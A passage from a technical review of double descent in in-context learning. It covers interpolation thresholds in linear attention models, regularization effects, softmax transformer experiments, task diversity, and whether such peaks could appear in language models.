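Even the weak penalty flattens the infinite peak into nearly a plateau, and the best penalty removes the peak, as in ordinary regression. Hernandez and colleagues also found a plateau instead of a peak in some of their language models. In this calculation, a little regularization is enough to produce one, but it may not have been the cause in their runs.

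### The threshold as a critical point

At the threshold, the effective ridge is about $\sqrt\lambda$ for small $\lambda$, and the error is about $\rho/(2\sqrt\lambda)$. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore raises the peak error from 0.60 to about 5.1. *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains this behaviour by treating the threshold as a critical point, like the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization.

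In the paper's analogy, $\tau$ is the temperature, the effective ridge $\xi$ is the magnetization, and the ridge penalty is an external magnetic field. Below $\tau = 1$, $\xi$ is positive even without a penalty, just as a cold magnet stays magnetized without a field. As $\tau$ approaches 1 from below, $\xi$ falls to zero in proportion to $1-\tau$. The response of $\xi$ to a small penalty grows as $1/|\tau-1|$, and this response is a factor in the part of the test error that diverges.

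Below the threshold, where there are fewer sequences than parameters, some combinations of parameters don't affect the training error, so training leaves them where they started. These flat directions make up a fraction $1-\tau$ of the total. In the simplified formula above, this fraction equals $\xi/(1+\xi)$ when there is no penalty.

Kim, Choi and colleagues also show that the peak at $\tau = 1$ comes from differences between the parameters learned from different training sets. When they replaced the training data's contribution to the regression with its average over all possible training sets, which removes these differences, the calculated error curve had no peak.

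At $\tau = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the average of the learned matrices is 0.9 times the identity, which is nearly right. A model with that average matrix would have a test error of 0.11. A typical single model has an error of 1.10, so nine-tenths of that error comes from the random choice of training sequences. Averaging models trained on different sequences would remove most of it.

The peak's square-root dependence on the ridge penalty may also explain how it grows with training time. Stopping gradient descent after a time $t$ has roughly the same effect as a ridge penalty of $1/t$, so the peak should grow roughly as $\sqrt t$. Yang, Miao and Bordelon found this rate at the threshold in their regression model.

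Kim, Choi and colleagues confirmed their predictions in simulations of the linear model. The analogy explains how the peak grows and how regularization affects it, but it doesn't show that the result holds for ordinary transformers.

### Tests on softmax transformers

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary attention behaves in the same way. They trained four architectures:

- a linear-attention layer with all its parameters;
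- a softmax-attention layer on its own;
- two blocks, each with softmax attention and a small feedforward network;
- three such blocks.

The experiments used 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. Each model trained on a fixed set of sequences until its training error stopped falling, which typically took about 10,000 epochs. For all the architectures, the test error showed a double-descent peak as the number of training sequences varied.

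The researchers located the interpolation threshold by training models on datasets of different sizes for a fixed number of gradient steps, then looking for the size at which the training error rose sharply and began to vary much more. Below that size, a model could fit every sequence. A threshold defined this way depends on the length of training as well as the architecture, as in the definition of effective model complexity by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues.

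The theory says that the threshold should grow as $d^2$. The fitted exponents were close to 2 in most cases:

| Architecture | Fitted exponent | Growth when $d$ goes from 20 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2 | 16 times |
| Linear attention | 1.87 | 13 times |
| Softmax attention only | 1.66 | 10 times |
| Two blocks | 2.13 | 19 times |
| Three blocks | 2.08 | 18 times |

The exponent for softmax attention alone is noticeably low. The agreement in the other cases is less surprising than it looks, because every weight matrix in these transformers has $(d+1)^2$ entries, so the number of parameters grows as $d^2$ by design. A threshold that depended only on the parameter count would give the same exponent. To tell whether the threshold depends on $d$ itself or on the parameter count, someone would have to change the size of the network while keeping $d$ fixed.

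These runs also used short contexts, with $\ell = d$, and very little noise, with $\rho = 0.01$. With so few pairs, the linear model's estimate of $w$ is poor, and its errors act like additional noise. When there are many tasks, the general formula for $\tau > 1$ becomes

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\left(\rho+\frac{q}{1+q}\right), \qquad q = \frac{(1+\rho)\,d}{\ell}.$$

The bracketed term is 0.51 here, so the effective noise is about fifty times the value set in the experiment. The linear model's error can't fall below 0.51 however many sequences it trains on, while the best possible method would reach about 0.11 from the same pairs.

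At this noise level, the formula for $\tau < 1$ also gives no first descent, since the predicted error starts at 1.01 and rises until the threshold. Lu and colleagues likewise describe the error in these experiments as rising up to the threshold and then falling. The test therefore confirms the peak and the descent after it better than the full pattern of fall, rise and fall.

### Longer contexts in training and in testing

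With many tasks, longer training contexts always lower the linear model's error in the formula above, but with few tasks they can raise it. The next table gives the error from the general formula without a ridge penalty, for $n = 10d^2$ sequences, $\rho = 0.1$ and half as many distinct tasks as dimensions.

| Pairs per dimension ($\ell/d$) | Test error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
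| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.15 |

At 100 pairs per dimension, the model does worse than one that always predicts zero, even though it trained on ten times as many sequences as it has parameters.

The explanation resembles the one for ordinary least squares. A set of only $d/2$ task vectors leaves half of the directions in task space uncovered. In those directions, the estimates $\hat w$ vary during training only because of noise. Longer contexts reduce this noise, so the regression divides by a small singular value. A new task extends fully along the uncovered directions, so the poorly determined coefficients cause large errors.

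This rise depends on having almost no regularization, and it isn't double descent. Lu and colleagues show that the divergence disappears if the context becomes infinitely long while the penalty is still positive, and suggest that increasing the penalty with context length could remove it. They leave open whether there is a good reason to use such a penalty.

So far, the test sequences have had the same number of pairs as the training sequences. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, varied the two lengths separately and found that the linear model's error always falls as the test context gets longer. In its formula, the test length appears in only one term, proportional to $1/\ell_{\text{test}}$. Changing the training length changes the learned matrix $\Gamma$,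 but once training has fixed $\Gamma$, more pairs in the prompt only make the estimate of $w$ more accurate.

### From memorized tasks to new ones

Training on more distinct tasks also changes what the model learns. Lu and colleagues considered $n$ training sequences that share $k$ task vectors, and compared the model's error on new tasks with its error on new sequences from the training tasks. A large gap means the model relies on having seen the tasks before.

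As the contexts and the training set grow together, the gap approaches

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\left(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac{\ell/d}{\tau}\right)\quad (k<d),$$

and it is zero for $k > d$. The reason is geometric. Up to $k = d$, each new random task adds a direction that the earlier ones didn't cover. After that, the training tasks cover the whole space, and a model that handles all of them can handle any combination of them.

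A method that only memorizes tasks improves much more slowly. The best such method averages the $k$ known tasks, weighting each by how likely it is to have produced the examples. It does well on a new task only if one of the known tasks is close to it, so the number of tasks it needs grows exponentially with $d$.

Lu and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier experiment by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In that experiment, full transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing method. Those trained on more than a certain number of tasks came close to the best ridge regression for the examples in the prompt, even on tasks they had never seen. In the linear model, the same switch occurs at $k = d$. In Lu and colleagues' own tests with two-block transformers, the gap approached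 zero with somewhat fewer tasks than dimensions, so the more flexible network may need fewer training tasks.

The location of the transition seems to depend on how many directions the tasks vary in. Letey and colleagues show that if all the training tasks lie in half of the dimensions, the transition comes at $k = d/2$. They also find that more training tasks can make performance worse if the test tasks depend heavily on directions that were weak in training. In some cases with few training tasks, the error was lower when training covered a narrower range of tasks than testing.

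A small number of tasks can also affect the interpolation threshold. With infinitely long contexts, the estimate $\hat w$ is exact, and $k < d$ task vectors provide only about $kd$ independent equations for the $d^2$ parameters, so the threshold moves from $n = d^2$ to $n = kd$. With long but finite contexts, Kim, Choi and colleagues find that the peak stays at $n = d^2$, but the effective ridge is already very small from about $n = kd$ onwards. Even in this solvable model, the parameter count alone isn't always enough to predict where the effective ridge becomes very small.

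#### A generalizing solution that training later loses

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show that transformers can memorize tasks without seeing any sequence twice. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain moves at random between ten states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The transformer could predict the next state by counting what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or by identifying the chain and recalling its probabilities.

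There were three outcomes, depending on the number of chains:

- **With few chains**, the transformer memorized them and failed on new ones.
- **With an intermediate number**, it first learned to count, and so could handle new chains, but lost that ability as it memorized the old ones.
- **With many chains**, it learned to count and, according to their analysis, would keep doing so however long it trained.

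In the intermediate range, the error on new chains fell and then rose while the training loss kept improving. Gibson and colleagues interpret this as a form of overfitting. Unlike in epoch-wise double descent, the error did not fall again, because training ended in memorization.

The counting method used an induction head and the memorizing method didn't, so this is a small, controlled case in which memorization replaces an induction head that already works. Hernandez and colleagues suspected something similar in their models trained on repeated text. The cause may differ, though, because their models memorized particular documents, while these transformers memorized the rules that generated the sequences.

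### A peak inside the prompt

The transformer trained by Garg and colleagues showed a different double descent, in which the variable was the number of examples in the prompt. They trained it on outputs without noise, then tested it on prompts with noisy outputs. Its error had the double-descent shape known from least squares, and closely matched the error of least squares except when the number of examples was near 20, the number of dimensions.

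This peak comes from the method the transformer learned. It can't come from fitting the training set, because every training prompt was new. Least squares is the best method for noiseless examples, and the transformer learned something close to it, so it has the same peak as least squares when the examples are noisy.

The linear model shows no such peak as its test context grows. It only averages the products $y_i x_i$ and doesn't solve for the rule that fits the examples exactly, so it never divides by a small singular value. The transformer makes better use of clean examples but is more sensitive to noise near $\ell = d$. A regularized method would be best for noisy prompts, but Garg and colleagues point out that training on noiseless data did not reward learning one.

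Their tests with limited training data are closer to the setting of Lu and colleagues. They reused a fixed collection of prompts throughout training. The model learned some regression with 100,000 distinct prompts, and with a million it came close to the model that always saw new ones. Limiting only the task vectors did less harm. With 1,000 vectors the model still learned something, and 10,000 were nearly as good as an unlimited supply. Both numbers are far above the 20 that the linear theory would suggest for 20 dimensions, so the rule $k = d$ doesn't tell us how many tasks a large transformer needs to do well.

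### What a language model would need

Lu and colleagues say their double descent is unlikely to occur when every batch is new, as is mostly the case in language-model pretraining. Their calculation assumes a fixed set of sequences and a model trained until it fits them as exactly as it can. To show the same double descent, a language model would have to meet both conditions, and its training set would have to contain about as much information as the model can fit. It would also need weak regularization, since even a small ridge penalty nearly flattened the curve.

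Ordinary pretraining doesn't meet these conditions. Training for thousands of epochs on a small corpus comes closer, and the bump that Muennighoff and colleagues found at 200 epochs came from such runs. But a language model predicts every token in a sequence, so one document gives it hundreds or thousands of targets instead of one, and we can't use the rule $n = d^2$ to locate its threshold.

The peak inside the prompt doesn't depend on repeated data, so in principle even a language model trained in a single pass could get worse at a numerical task as the number of noisy examples in its prompt approached the number of unknowns. This would require the model to use something close to unregularized least squares. But ordinary text contains plenty of noisy data, so pretraining should favour methods that allow for noise. Researchers could check for this peak by giving a language model regression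 problems with noisy outputs and increasing the number of examples from well below the number of unknowns to well above it.
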